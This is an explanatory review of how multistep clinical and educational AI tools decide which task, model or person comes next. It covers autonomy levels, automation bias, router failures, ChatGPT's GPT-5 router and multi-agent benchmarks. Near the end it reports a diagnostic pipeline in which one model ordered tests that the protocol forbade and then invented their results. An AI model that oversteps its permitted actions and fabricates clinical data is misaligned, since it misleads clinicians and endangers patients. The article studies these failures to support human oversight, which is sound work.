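# Human control of routing decisions in clinical and educational AI tools

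## What is a routing decision, and who can make it?

Older medical AI did one job at a time, such as marking a suspicious spot on a scan or turning blood results into a risk score. Newer tools run on large language models (LLMs, programs trained on huge amounts of text to read and write prose) and do several jobs in sequence. In a clinic, such a tool may question a patient, propose a diagnosis and draft a treatment plan. In a school, it may explain a topic, set practice and test the pupil. In medicine alone, *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provisionally counted 557 studies of multistep systems from January 2022 to July 2026.

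A routing decision is the choice of which task, component or person comes next in a multistep AI tool, and when. The resulting move is called a transition. Software can make the decision, a clinician or educator can make it, or the software and the person can share it. There are more ways to share it than the usual terms "autonomous" and "supervised" suggest.

### Two tools and their transitions

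A 58-year-old patient might use an app to tell an AI consultation assistant that he has felt tired and short of breath for two weeks. The assistant takes a history by asking him questions, lists possible diagnoses, drafts a plan that may include a blood test or a prescription, and sends him a message telling him what to do. A twelve-year-old might use an AI tutor on a school laptop. The tutor explains how to add fractions, gives her practice problems, and then tests her.

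| Tool | Transition | What has to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation assistant | First message → history | Does this case suit the tool, or does the man need an ambulance? |
| | History → diagnosis | Has the assistant asked enough? |
| | Diagnosis → plan | Is the list firm enough to act on? |
| | Plan → message | Is the plan fit to reach the patient? |
| | Any phase → clinician | Has the case gone beyond the tool? |
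| Tutor | Explanation → practice | Does the pupil understand enough to try? |
| | Practice → test | Has she mastered the method, or is she guessing? |
| | Test → next topic, or back to explanation | Does the result show that she can move on? |
| | Any phase → teacher | Does she need a person? |

Some of these decisions affect the patient's care, though they look clerical. If the assistant ends the history before asking about the man's new blood-pressure tablets, the diagnosis, the plan and the message will all be based on an incomplete history.

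### From router to orchestrator

Engineers mostly use "routing" to mean choosing which model answers. For example, a small, cheap model might answer a question about clinic hours, while a large one handles a report of breathlessness. Choosing which specialised component acts is different because the components do different jobs; a drug-interaction checker cannot take a patient's history. Deciding that a phase is finished means stopping the component that is already running. Escalation includes calling a human and handing off to a more cautious component.

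The risks differ as well. A poor choice of model usually lowers the quality of an answer somewhat, but somebody can read that answer. If a history ends too soon, or the system never calls a human, there may be nothing on the screen to notice. Evaluations do not reflect this difference very well. Fan and colleagues found that most studies report task scores such as accuracy, and that fewer check how a system selects its tools or how clinicians oversee it.

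A router is the part of a system that makes a single routing decision, and in its simplest form it is a function. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) gives a compact version. There are N models. The router R reads a query q and returns a number from 1 to N, and the model with that number writes the answer; if R(q) = 2, the second model answers. The best router is the one that maximises

λ × quality − cost

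where λ sets how heavily quality counts against cost. Suppose a large model scores 0.9 for quality and costs 5 units per query, while a small one scores 0.8 and costs 1. At λ = 10 the small model wins, by 7 to 4. At λ = 100 the large one wins, by 85 to 79. The query is the same in both cases, and only the developer's setting has changed.

A designer can add a clinician to the list as option N + 1, with a high cost per case, so that escalation becomes one more output of the router. This is convenient to engineer but slightly worrying medically, because the same λ used to choose between two chatbots would also limit which cases reach a doctor, unless the designer adds a separate rule for dangerous cases.

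A consultation needs more than one routing decision per query, so *LLMRouter* (2026) treats routing as a sequential process. The router scores the candidate models against a state, which includes the query, the user's persona and the interaction so far, and then picks an action. It can also split a query into parts, send them to different models and combine the replies. Each exchange changes the state used for the next decision. If the consultation assistant leans towards a diagnosis of anaemia early on, its next questions may well be about anaemia.

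An orchestrator is the part that runs the whole sequence, making many routing decisions and passing results along. *Dr. AGENTONOMICS* (2026) describes a teaching system built around an orchestrator, with several roles including tutor and lecturer. The orchestrator detects what kind of task a request is, switches to the procedure for the matching role, and handles the transition when a conversation moves from one role to another.

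Orchestrators differ in where routing decisions are made, and *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) describes the main patterns. In sequential orchestration, agents (software components that can carry out tasks) run in a fixed order, and each passes its output to the next. A central agent may instead send tasks to specialist agents, or break a large task into pieces and delegate them. In adaptive orchestration, the agents themselves decide when to hand over a task and to whom. In the loosest patterns, which have no central controller, agents pass work among themselves or pick up tasks that suit them. Unlike these loosest patterns, a fixed order or a central agent gives a clinician a known place to step in.

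In the fixed line, the designer makes every routing decision before the tool runs, though it is easy to forget that the designer is the one deciding. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) argues that designers should do more of this in medicine. It argues that when LLMs choose their own next step, paths become unstable and accountability becomes unclear, particularly when consequences build up over several steps. It proposes a fixed graph of permitted steps, with conditions on the branches and points at which a human reviews. In one example, a component estimates osteoporosis risk from a routine CT scan, and the software then picks from branches that people defined in advance. Low-risk patients may receive educational material. For high-risk patients, the system runs the education component and two others in parallel, and a clinician then confirms, modifies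 or rejects the pathway.

### Who makes the transition

There are four basic arrangements for any single transition. The human can start the step while the tool waits, as when the teacher opens the fractions test for each pupil. The AI can propose the step and the human confirm it, as when the tutor marks a pupil as ready and the teacher agrees with a click. The AI can take the step while a human reviews it or stands ready to stop it, as when the test starts by itself and the teacher sees it on a dashboard. Or the AI can act alone, as when the tutor runs the whole course and the teacher plays no part. AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, uses a common shorthand for the last three: a human in the loop approves before anything happens, a human on the loop supervises and can intervene, and a human out of the loop does neither.

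Full autonomy means that the software makes every transition without case-by-case approval. Under supervised orchestration, a clinician or educator starts, approves or can stop the transitions that matter. The strictest form of this control is a gate, a transition that cannot happen until a named person approves it. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) gives the example of high-risk drugs, for which the system generates no order and sends nothing to the pharmacy until a clinician approves in writing.

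"The AI acts and a human reviews" can mean that the review happens before or after the AI's result takes effect. Under asynchronous oversight, a human reviews the result after the AI has finished a phase but before the result takes effect, so the reviewer can still stop a mistake from reaching the patient. If the message has already gone out, the reviewer can only try to repair the damage.

The most useful classification of these arrangements for clinical tools comes from *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026), a viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. It proposes a gradient of five levels, A0 to A4. A level applies to a particular task and action within a particular workflow, so one product can be at several levels at once. The table applies the levels to the consultation assistant, using illustrative examples that are not Liu and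 Liu's own.

| Level | Example in the consultation assistant | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Explains what a blood count measures | Human starts each step |
| A1, advisory decision support | Suggests a blood count for this man; the clinician writes the order | Human starts each step, with advice |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Fills in the order and holds it until the clinician approves | AI proposes, human confirms |
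| A3, bounded delegated action | Orders the blood count itself, within limits that the clinic has set | AI acts, human may review or stop it |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Adjusts the man's treatment from week to week as results arrive | AI acts alone |

Two boundaries matter most. Liu and Liu call the line between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary, because executable actions begin there. Below it, the tool gives advice that a clinician has to turn into an order. Above it, the tool prepares something that will run on release, so the release requires explicit, informed authorisation for that case. The difference on the screen may be only a button, but writing an order makes the clinician think about it at least a little, while pressing a button may not.

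Case-by-case authorisation ends at the delegation boundary, between A2 and A3. At A3, nobody has to approve this blood count for this man at the time. Giving a clinician a stop button does not move the tool back to A2, because being able to stop an action is different from having authorised it.

Other schemes draw an important line in much the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical one, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* holds that drafting an order set for approval and placing an order are different levels of agency. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a draft Utah law separates assistive systems, which take no clinical action without a provider's "affirmative decision", from directive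 systems, which act before a provider reviews. However, level numbers are not equivalent across scales. The scale in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) stops at L3, and its example of L3, an agent that drafts an order and queues it for sign-off, is only A2 on Liu and Liu's gradient.

The gradient is also weak on routing, because it grades clinical actions and many routing decisions are not clinical actions. Suppose the assistant ends the history by itself, settles on a diagnosis, drafts the plan, and then waits for a clinician to approve the message. The message sits at A2, even though the software made every transition except the last and the clinician sees only the end of the path it chose. Liu and Liu's "decision influence" descriptor could record some of this, but it describes a configuration and does not determine its level. They also leave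 it to independent evaluation to establish whether different people would classify the same tool the same way.

### A separate level for each function

The idea that one system can be highly automated in one part and barely automated in another is older than LLMs. Engineers had earlier ranked automation on a single scale, and the best-known version was the ten levels of Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead divided the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each with its own level of automation. The consultation assistant's history, diagnosis, plan and message match these functions closely. A clinic could automate the history almost completely and have a doctor write every message.

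Whether the software or the clinician should decide can vary within a single tool. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* recommends that institutions divide a workflow into task units and assign each a tier based on its clinical risk, its urgency, how easily the output can be verified and how much the task depends on a physician's judgement of context. Certain triggers, such as severe or irreversible harm, then raise the level of review. The division of work can also vary between patients at the same step. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) argues that, under set criteria, AI should act alone on some cases and only support the clinician on others. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, proposes an agent that prepares routine, low-risk work for clinicians to review, with deliberate friction at high-risk transitions.

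These choices do not fit neatly on a single scale from more human control to less, because giving the software more autonomy does not always leave the clinician with less control. If the man with breathlessness mentions crushing chest pain, an assistant that alerts the emergency team without waiting for anyone's permission acts with more autonomy than one that asks first, but it also puts humans in charge of the case sooner.

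### Automation bias

A person who is given a decision may not really make it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on the absence of it, despite contrary evidence. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses a definition in which people treat automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", relying on the alert instead of checking for themselves.

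*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on decision aids, distinguishes two errors. A commission error happens when someone follows an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. A clinician could make this error by following the software without opening the chart, or after reading a chart that contradicts it. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. Lyell and colleagues found both errors among medical students using a simulated prescribing system.

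A clinician using the consultation assistant makes the first error by approving a drug even though the record shows that the patient is allergic to it. The second occurs when the assistant misses a warning sign in the history and the clinician, seeing no flag, assumes the case is routine. A teacher can make the first error by accepting the tutor's assessment that a pupil is ready for the test when her exercise book is full of guesses, and the second by overlooking a pupil who has been stuck for a week if the dashboard doesn't flag her.

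Missed escalations are harder to catch through an approval step than wrong plans are. A clinician sees a wrong plan when asked to approve it, but if the assistant fails to escalate a case, no approval request appears. To find missed escalations, someone has to review the cases the tool did not flag, which is much of the work the clinic bought the tool to avoid.

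## How does automated routing work, and why does it fail?

Most automated routing relies on a trained classifier, a confidence threshold, a language model instructed to choose, or a fixed rule. Tools usually combine these. Suppose the 58-year-old man writes to the consultation assistant, "I get puffed on the stairs now, and my chest feels tight." The tool can answer with a small, cheap model, answer with a larger, slower one, or pass him to a clinician.

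### Four ways to choose the next step

A trained classifier learns from past examples. RouteLLM, a well-known family of routers, learned from about 80,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models, and from another 120,000 comparisons that its developers generated artificially. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* explains that the resulting function takes a new query and estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's. The estimate for the breathless man would depend on how earlier visitors voted on messages like his. Those visitors voted for the answer they liked better, and nobody checked what happened to a patient afterwards.

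The router then compares that probability with a threshold to choose a model. With a threshold of 0.7, a query that scores 0.75 goes to the strong model and one that scores 0.65 goes to the weak one. A clinic can also use a threshold to send a case to a clinician whenever the assistant's confidence in its leading diagnosis drops below 0.8. This works only if the assistant's confidence tracks how often it is right. If the assistant is confident but wrong about the man's chest, his case won't be sent to the clinician.

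Changing a single threshold also affects several kinds of query at once. When one router's threshold was moved between 0.6 and 0.8, the share of mathematics questions going to the strong model dropped from 100% to zero, and other kinds of query, such as role-play, also moved to the weak model. An operator can't set a separate threshold for each kind of query without knowing which kind is coming.

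Developers can instead give a language model a list of routes and ask it to pick one. *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) studies a router of this type. For each request, the model writes a short record with five fields: a route, a confidence value, a flag for consulting memory, a flag for calling a tool, and a brief reason. Ordinary software then reads the record and acts on it. A developer can add a route just by adding a sentence to the instructions. A reviewer can read the model's stated reason, but it may not describe why the model chose that route.

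Fixed rules leave the least to the model. A state machine extends them into a fixed graph of permitted steps, like the one in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, with a condition on each transition. The move from history-taking to diagnosis might require answers about medicines, allergies and chest pain, and a "yes" on chest pain might lead only to a clinician. Anyone can read such rules before the tool runs, but the rules can fail in cases the designers did not foresee. For example, a rule that looks for the words "chest pain" will miss "my chest feels tight". Designers can instead let a language model judge whether a condition is met. The fixed structure still stops the tool from jumping straight from history-taking to prescription, but each branch then depends on how well the model reads the message.

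### What the usual objective leaves out

The usual objective for a router, λ × quality − cost, counts safety as part of average quality. This can lead to bad medical decisions even when the router optimizes the objective correctly.

Suppose the small model handles routine messages as well as the large one but scores 0.8 lower on an emergency, and the large model costs 4 units more per message. Let p be the probability that a message is an emergency. With λ = 100, the large model is worth its cost only if

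100 × 0.8 × p > 4

so p has to exceed 5%. A message with a 4% chance of being an emergency goes to the small model. Over 1,000 such messages, 40 emergencies get the worse answer. The router saves 4,000 units of cost and loses 3,200 units of weighted quality, so by its own formula it has done well. Few doctors would treat a 4% chance of a heart attack as routine.

Raising λ to 1,000 helps by lowering the cut-off to 0.5%, but it also sends the large model any routine message on which that model is even slightly better (by more than 0.004), so much of the saving disappears. The underlying problem is that a quality score from 0 to 1 cannot rate a missed heart attack any lower than a useless answer about parking, since both can only fall to 0. A designer can add a separate penalty for missed emergencies, but someone then has to make a clinical judgement about how large it should be.

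*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* found a related problem in routers available in 2025. Each router chose between a strong model, GPT-4o, and a weak one, either Llama-3 8B or Mistral-7B, all of which are now old. The researchers collected questions that the weak model could answer as well as the strong one, including one-step arithmetic and beginners' programming exercises. They also used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set for testing whether models refuse. They then counted how many requests each router sent to the strong model.

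| Router | Simple code | Simple mathematics | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (open source) | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| BERT classifier (open source) | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| Language-model classifier (open source) | 92% | 100% | 48% |
| Amazon Bedrock router for Meta models | 32% | 70% | 69% |
| Amazon Bedrock router for Anthropic models | 30% | 64% | 10% |

A coin toss would have sent about half of the queries in each column to the stronger model. The open-source routers had apparently learned to send code and mathematics questions to the stronger model, even when they were easy. When the researchers added mathematical or programming keywords to other kinds of query, the routing decision changed in 98% of cases on average.

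Sending easy sums to an expensive model only wastes money. The last column is more worrying, because the weak model was also less safe. Mistral-7B complied with every harmful request, while GPT-4o refused all the plainly worded ones but complied with 60% when the researchers used persuasive language. Of 48 harmful requests that went to the weak model, 45 closely resembled examples in the router's training data, which suggests that the router learned to send them there from that data.

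These requests came from people trying to misuse a model, and nobody tested messages from patients. The Meta router also did much better than the others, so the fault is avoidable. Still, danger is different from difficulty, and a router that has learned a rough proxy for difficulty may classify a short, plainly written message about a tight chest as routine.

### How a rare route can break

Zhou and Chan tested whether a router stays accurate when developers make its output cheaper. They ran the same routing task in 48 set-ups with 324 requests each, 15,552 in total. The router chose between four routes: chat, task, developer and document. In some set-ups the model wrote out the full record, and in others it wrote a compact code that local software expanded into the record. With Google's Gemini, the compact version cut tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for)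 from about 126,000 to 46,000.

Gemini's accuracy on the chat route was 88.9% in both versions, but on the developer route it fell from 88.9% to 40.7%. Meta's Llama fell from about 89% to zero on the developer route, though its accuracy on the chat route also dropped sharply.

Overall accuracy on Gemini also fell, from 86% to 63%, so a team that checked only that figure would have noticed the damage in this test. The team might miss it in a real service where few messages need the specialist route. If 95% of messages were ordinary chat and 5% needed that route, the same collapse would lower overall accuracy only from 88.9% to 86.5%. Most clinics would see a drop closer to this smaller one, because emergencies are a small share of the messages patients send them.

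The software would not have detected a wrong route either, because every compact record from Gemini was in a valid format. The next component would have received a well-formed instruction to do the wrong job. Zhou and Chan did not measure what happened after a wrong route, and their pool of requests was small. The pool deliberately included interrupted conversations and edge cases, which partly explains why even the best set-up chose the wrong route about one time in seven.

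### The ChatGPT router

Hundreds of millions of people have used an automated router in ChatGPT. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on signals that included when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and measured correctness. The first two signals depend on users' reactions, and a user with chest tightness may be pleased with an answer that falsely reassures them.

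GPT-5's router broke on launch day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for part of the day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said OpenAI was also changing how the router chose between models, and promised to show users more clearly which model was answering. Until then, users who got a poor answer had little way to tell whether the model or the routing was at fault. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that many users resented the loss of control. OpenAI soon brought back the older GPT-4o for paying users.

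In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that the company was testing this kind of switching. Switching was temporary and happened message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. By October, the destination had changed for users who had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) described sending their conversations with signs of acute distress to the fast GPT-5 Instant instead, so that help would come sooner.

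Switching message by message can miss risks that only become clear over a longer conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* notes that a message may look harmless alone while a longer pattern is concerning, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced updates for risks that emerge over time. The same problem arises in medicine, where a patient may mention weight loss in one message and night sweats ten messages later, and either symptom alone might not trigger a switch.

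On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for users on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gave slow answers and cost as the two likely reasons. Reasoning models could take minutes to answer, and a source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users. Altman had said that the router raised the use of these more expensive models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the paid Plus plan. The change also meant that free users' conversations were no longer automatically sent to reasoning models when they showed signs of distress. OpenAI defended the change by saying that the default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, now scored better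 on safety benchmarks.

That defence may be sound, since a wrong choice between two models matters less if both are safe. But pupils using the free version would have lost a safety transition that month without their teacher deciding anything, partly because other people were unwilling to wait longer for answers.

Since then, OpenAI has handed much of the choice back to users. During 2026 it made automatic switching a setting that people could turn on or off (*GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*), and in August it introduced a slider for paying users and a "Think" button for free ones (*Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*). GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT in October 2026 with reasoning levels from Instant to Extra High (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). Users on the Plus and Pro plans now choose the level themselves. According to OpenAI's GPT-6 help page, Instant no longer moves to a higher level for complex requests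 on those plans, even if the user asks it to think harder, but ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". Business and education workspaces have their own arrangements for automatic switching.

### From one decision to a sequence

ChatGPT's router picks a model for one message. An orchestrator also has to get the work to the right component intact at every transition. *CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) tests only this delivery. In its main experiment, each of 25 agents holds a coded message it cannot read and the key to another agent's message. Each agent must get its message to the agent with the right key and get the decoded text back. Agents can write only to their direct neighbours, but they can all see the full map of the network.

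The map has four layouts. In a star, a central hub connects all the other agents. In a chain, each agent can reach only the agents before and after it, and a ring is a chain with its ends joined. In the two-group layout, agents write only to members of the other group. The table gives the share of agents that recovered their message when all messages followed a strict format. The eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download, range from 4 billion to 753 billion parameters.

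| Model | Star | Two groups | Chain | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 91% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 87% | 69% |
| Gemma4-31B | 100% | 100% | 85% | 89% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 100% | 55% | 75% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 99% | 36% | 57% |
| Devstral-2-24B | 39% | 27% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 27% | 64% | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12% | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 9% | 5% | 0% |
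| gpt-oss-20b | 4% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

The experiment supports short routes more clearly than it supports central control. Five models perform perfectly in the star layout, where a central hub passes the messages, but they do about as well in the two-group layout, which has no single hub. In both layouts, no message needs more than two hops, while routes in a chain or ring get longer as agents join.

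Model size does not explain why the two gpt-oss models failed. They could not send several messages in one turn, so when two requests arrived together, they handled one and dropped the other. A clinical component with the same defect might act on a new blood result but miss a symptom reported at the same time. GLM-5.2 had a high success rate but used twice the minimum number of messages on the chain, and 45% of them were duplicates.

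CypherMAS does not test judgement about which task is due. Every agent is given the correct recipient for its message from the start, whereas a consultation assistant has to work out whether the history is complete. Kostromin and colleagues also ran each set-up only three times in the main experiment and did not include closed frontier models.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three categories: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. The taxonomy comes from a study of seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. The paper's dataset covers 1,642 recorded runs.

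Several of the failure modes amount to wrong transitions. Repeating a completed step made up 15.7% of all failures, failing to recognise that the task was complete made up 12.4%, and stopping too early made up 6.2%, which is about a third in total. In a consultation, the assistant would ask about the man's tablets twice, keep asking questions after it had enough information, or end the history before asking about the tablets. The frameworks were general-purpose, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often clinical tools fail in these ways.

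MAST is also incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared it with a newer list of 65 failure types, using failures collected from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. It found that 63% of these failures were of types missing from MAST. MAST also assumes that the agents share one orchestrator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents with separate owners and adds failures such as never discovering that another agent has the needed ability. A hospital's assistant that hands patients over to a family doctor's system could fail this way.

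### How small errors add up

Suppose an assistant makes ten transitions per consultation and each is correct 98% of the time. If errors are independent and nothing ever repairs them, the chance of a consultation with no wrong transition is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

If each transition is correct 98% of the time, about 18 consultations in 100 would contain at least one wrong transition. At 95% the figure rises to about 40, and at 99.9% it falls to about 1. The 98% is illustrative and does not come from any clinical tool.

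Real errors are rarely independent and tend to cluster in the same patients, such as those who describe their symptoms in an unusual way. Suppose one patient in ten is hard for the tool, which gets 85% of transitions right for these patients and about 99.4% for everyone else. The tool still gets 98% of transitions right on average, and the share of fault-free consultations rises to about 87%. But only 20% of consultations with the hard patients are fault-free, and these patients may well be the people least able to spot the errors.

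An early error can also cause later ones. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents working in sequence to estimate a probability. The later stages did not check whether the early evidence had any substance, and the system still settled on a confident figure. If the 98% refers to transitions with no earlier mistake, a cascade like this leaves the 82% unchanged but makes the remaining 18% worse, because one early mistake can spoil every later step.

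Repairing errors at later steps raises the share of consultations that end without an uncorrected fault. That share is about 90% if later steps catch and fix half of all wrong transitions before they do harm, and 98% if they catch and fix nine in ten. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes to reach this level of reliability through redundancy and consensus. For example, with three independent routers that are each right 98% of the time, a majority vote can fail only when at least two are wrong, which happens in about 0.12% of transitions. Almost 99% of ten-step consultations would then be free of faults.

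That calculation holds only if the votes are independent. Three copies of one model are likely to misread the same message in the same way, and when they do, the vote adds very little. Letting the agents discuss the case first can make the result worse. In another example from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, agents criticised each other's estimates, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

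Repair also requires something or someone to notice the error. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied failures that set off none of the detectors in a working agent system and that people discovered hours to months later. A missed escalation could easily go unnoticed in the same way. Adding a human corrector can introduce errors as well as fix them, since people also overrule correct transitions.

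The calculation treats all wrong transitions as equally serious, but the man could die if the tool fails to send him to a clinician, whereas an unnecessary question takes only a few seconds of his time. A clinic would learn more from the error rate of each transition, especially each escalation, than from the share of runs without errors.

### Will better models fix it?

For message delivery, the evidence mostly supports the view that better models will fix brittle routing. When agents could write in free text, success on the CypherMAS chain rose from 37% with Qwen3.6-27B to 96% with its same-sized successor, Qwen3.8-27B. With the strict format, success rose only from 36% to 55%, so the way developers package messages still mattered. The routers in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* are older than both Qwen models, so their exact percentages should not be used to judge current products.

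Cemri and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that better models would not be enough, because even organisations of capable people fail when they are badly structured. They supported this by showing that changes to a system's design improved results. The progress on CypherMAS counts against a strong version of the claim, at least for failures of delivery. It is weaker evidence about judging when a task is complete, which CypherMAS leaves out.

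Better models should also reduce the problem with the objective. A more capable router could sort many of the messages rated at a 4% chance of emergency into some that are almost certainly harmless and a few that are probably serious, and the formula would then route the serious ones correctly. It can do this only if the message, or the answer to a good follow-up question, contains the necessary information. Where real doubt remains, even a perfectly calibrated router will send a message with a 4% risk to the cheap model if its developers set the cut-off at 5%.

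The December 2025 change to ChatGPT apparently had more to do with waiting times and cost than with routing ability. OpenAI's argument that the default model had become safer is reasonable when the choice is between two models that do the same job, but weaker when it is between software and a person. However good the small model becomes, it cannot examine the man with the tight chest, so the tool still has to detect that he needs a person to examine him.

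## How well do self-directing systems perform in clinical work?

Systems that route their own work have done well in some tests on recorded or simulated cases and badly in others. The best evidence from real patients comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening in more than 100,000 women. But the software made only one kind of routing decision, and a radiologist still read every image.

### Dividing the work

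An orchestrator helps most when many unrelated jobs arrive at once. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) simulated a busy hospital with batches of 5 to 80 tasks. The tasks were finding research abstracts about cancer, extracting details from discharge notes, and calculating drug doses. In one arrangement, a single agent with all the tools received the whole batch. In the other, an orchestrator sent each task to its own worker, which had one tool and saw only that task. Both arrangements ran on GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B.

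Mount Sinai's *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care* compares a single agent with a multi-agent system run by an orchestrator. As batches grew from 5 tasks to 80, average accuracy fell from 90.6% to 65.3% with the orchestrator and from 73.1% to 16.6% without it. The best model, GPT-4.1-mini, stayed above 91% at every batch size with the orchestrator but dropped from 96% to 33.9% without it. The single agent had to keep the whole batch in one growing prompt, and at 80 tasks it used 3.9 million tokens, compared with 60,000 with the orchestrator. The orchestrator also logs every step, so staff can trace a wrong answer to its source.

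These are large differences, but the routing was easy because each of the three kinds of task had one obvious tool. A short script that gave every task to a fresh copy of the model would probably have done about as well. The benefit seems to come from keeping the tasks separate, and few hospitals would put 80 tasks into one prompt. Answers also had to match the expected text exactly, and some large single-agent batches failed because they returned nothing in the required format. Klang and colleagues did not test any clinical decisions.

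Choosing which specialists to consult as a case unfolds is harder. In *Sparse Multi-Stage Expert-Agent Routing for Complex Clinical Reasoning*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a router to choose from a pool of AI specialists in fields such as infectious disease, radiology and genetics. The router first receives the symptoms, examination and early blood results. It scores each specialist and calls those above a threshold, which is higher for specialists that have just been active. The system uses their opinions to update the case summary, and the router chooses again when later evidence, such as scans, arrives.

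On published cases, the router cut the average number of specialists called from 17 to 3 with little or no loss in the quality of the conclusions. On 200 real cases that hospital teams had discussed, clinicians judged 91.5% of its diagnoses correct. This is probably the best recent result for automated routing in diagnosis. But the evaluation was retrospective, and the system worked from evidence that doctors had already gathered, so it never had to decide what to ask a patient or whether the patient needed an ambulance.

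Other studies found smaller gains or none. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, describes a benchmark in which clinical agents used 10 to 100 times as many tokens and raised accuracy by a statistically insignificant 0.5% to 8.9%. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* tested written cases and found that dividing the work among agents helped reliably only when the prompts also included clinical guidelines. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026), a retrospective study, groups of up to four agents voted on how urgent each case was and did worse than one specially trained model. Letting the agents see each other's answers and revise their own raised their error rate from 33% to more than 43%.

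### Better parts, worse diagnoses

Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether a hospital that divides diagnosis into steps would do well to buy the best component for each one. They used existing records of 2,400 patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis, and split diagnosis into three jobs: ordering examinations and tests, reading laboratory values as high, normal or low, and naming the disease. They tried eight models at each job on half of the cases, built a "best of breed" pipeline from the top model for each job, and compared it with 25 other pipelines on the other half.

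The table compares it with the most accurate pipeline. The figures beside the models are their scores from the first round.

| | Best of breed | Most accurate pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Requests tests | GPT-4o (0.107) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.091) |
| Reads laboratory values | GPT-4.1 (85.4%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (83.9%) |
| Names the disease | Gemini 2.0 Flash (78.0%) | GPT-4o (76.5%) |
| **Correct diagnoses, whole pipeline** | **67.7%** | **77.4%** |
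| Cases with too little information gathered | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Cases with invented test results | 13.9% | 0.4% |

One pipeline correctly diagnosed about ten more patients in every hundred than another, even though each of its parts had scored lower than its counterpart.

The best-of-breed pipeline failed mainly in the handovers. GPT-4o sometimes marked the information as complete when an important scan was missing, and the orchestrator passed the case on. Gemini then had too little information. In 165 of the 1,190 test cases, it tried to order tests itself, which the protocol did not allow, and then made up the results. Of the 174 cases that the more accurate pipeline got right and the best-of-breed pipeline got wrong, 81 involved invented results and 63 involved missing information.

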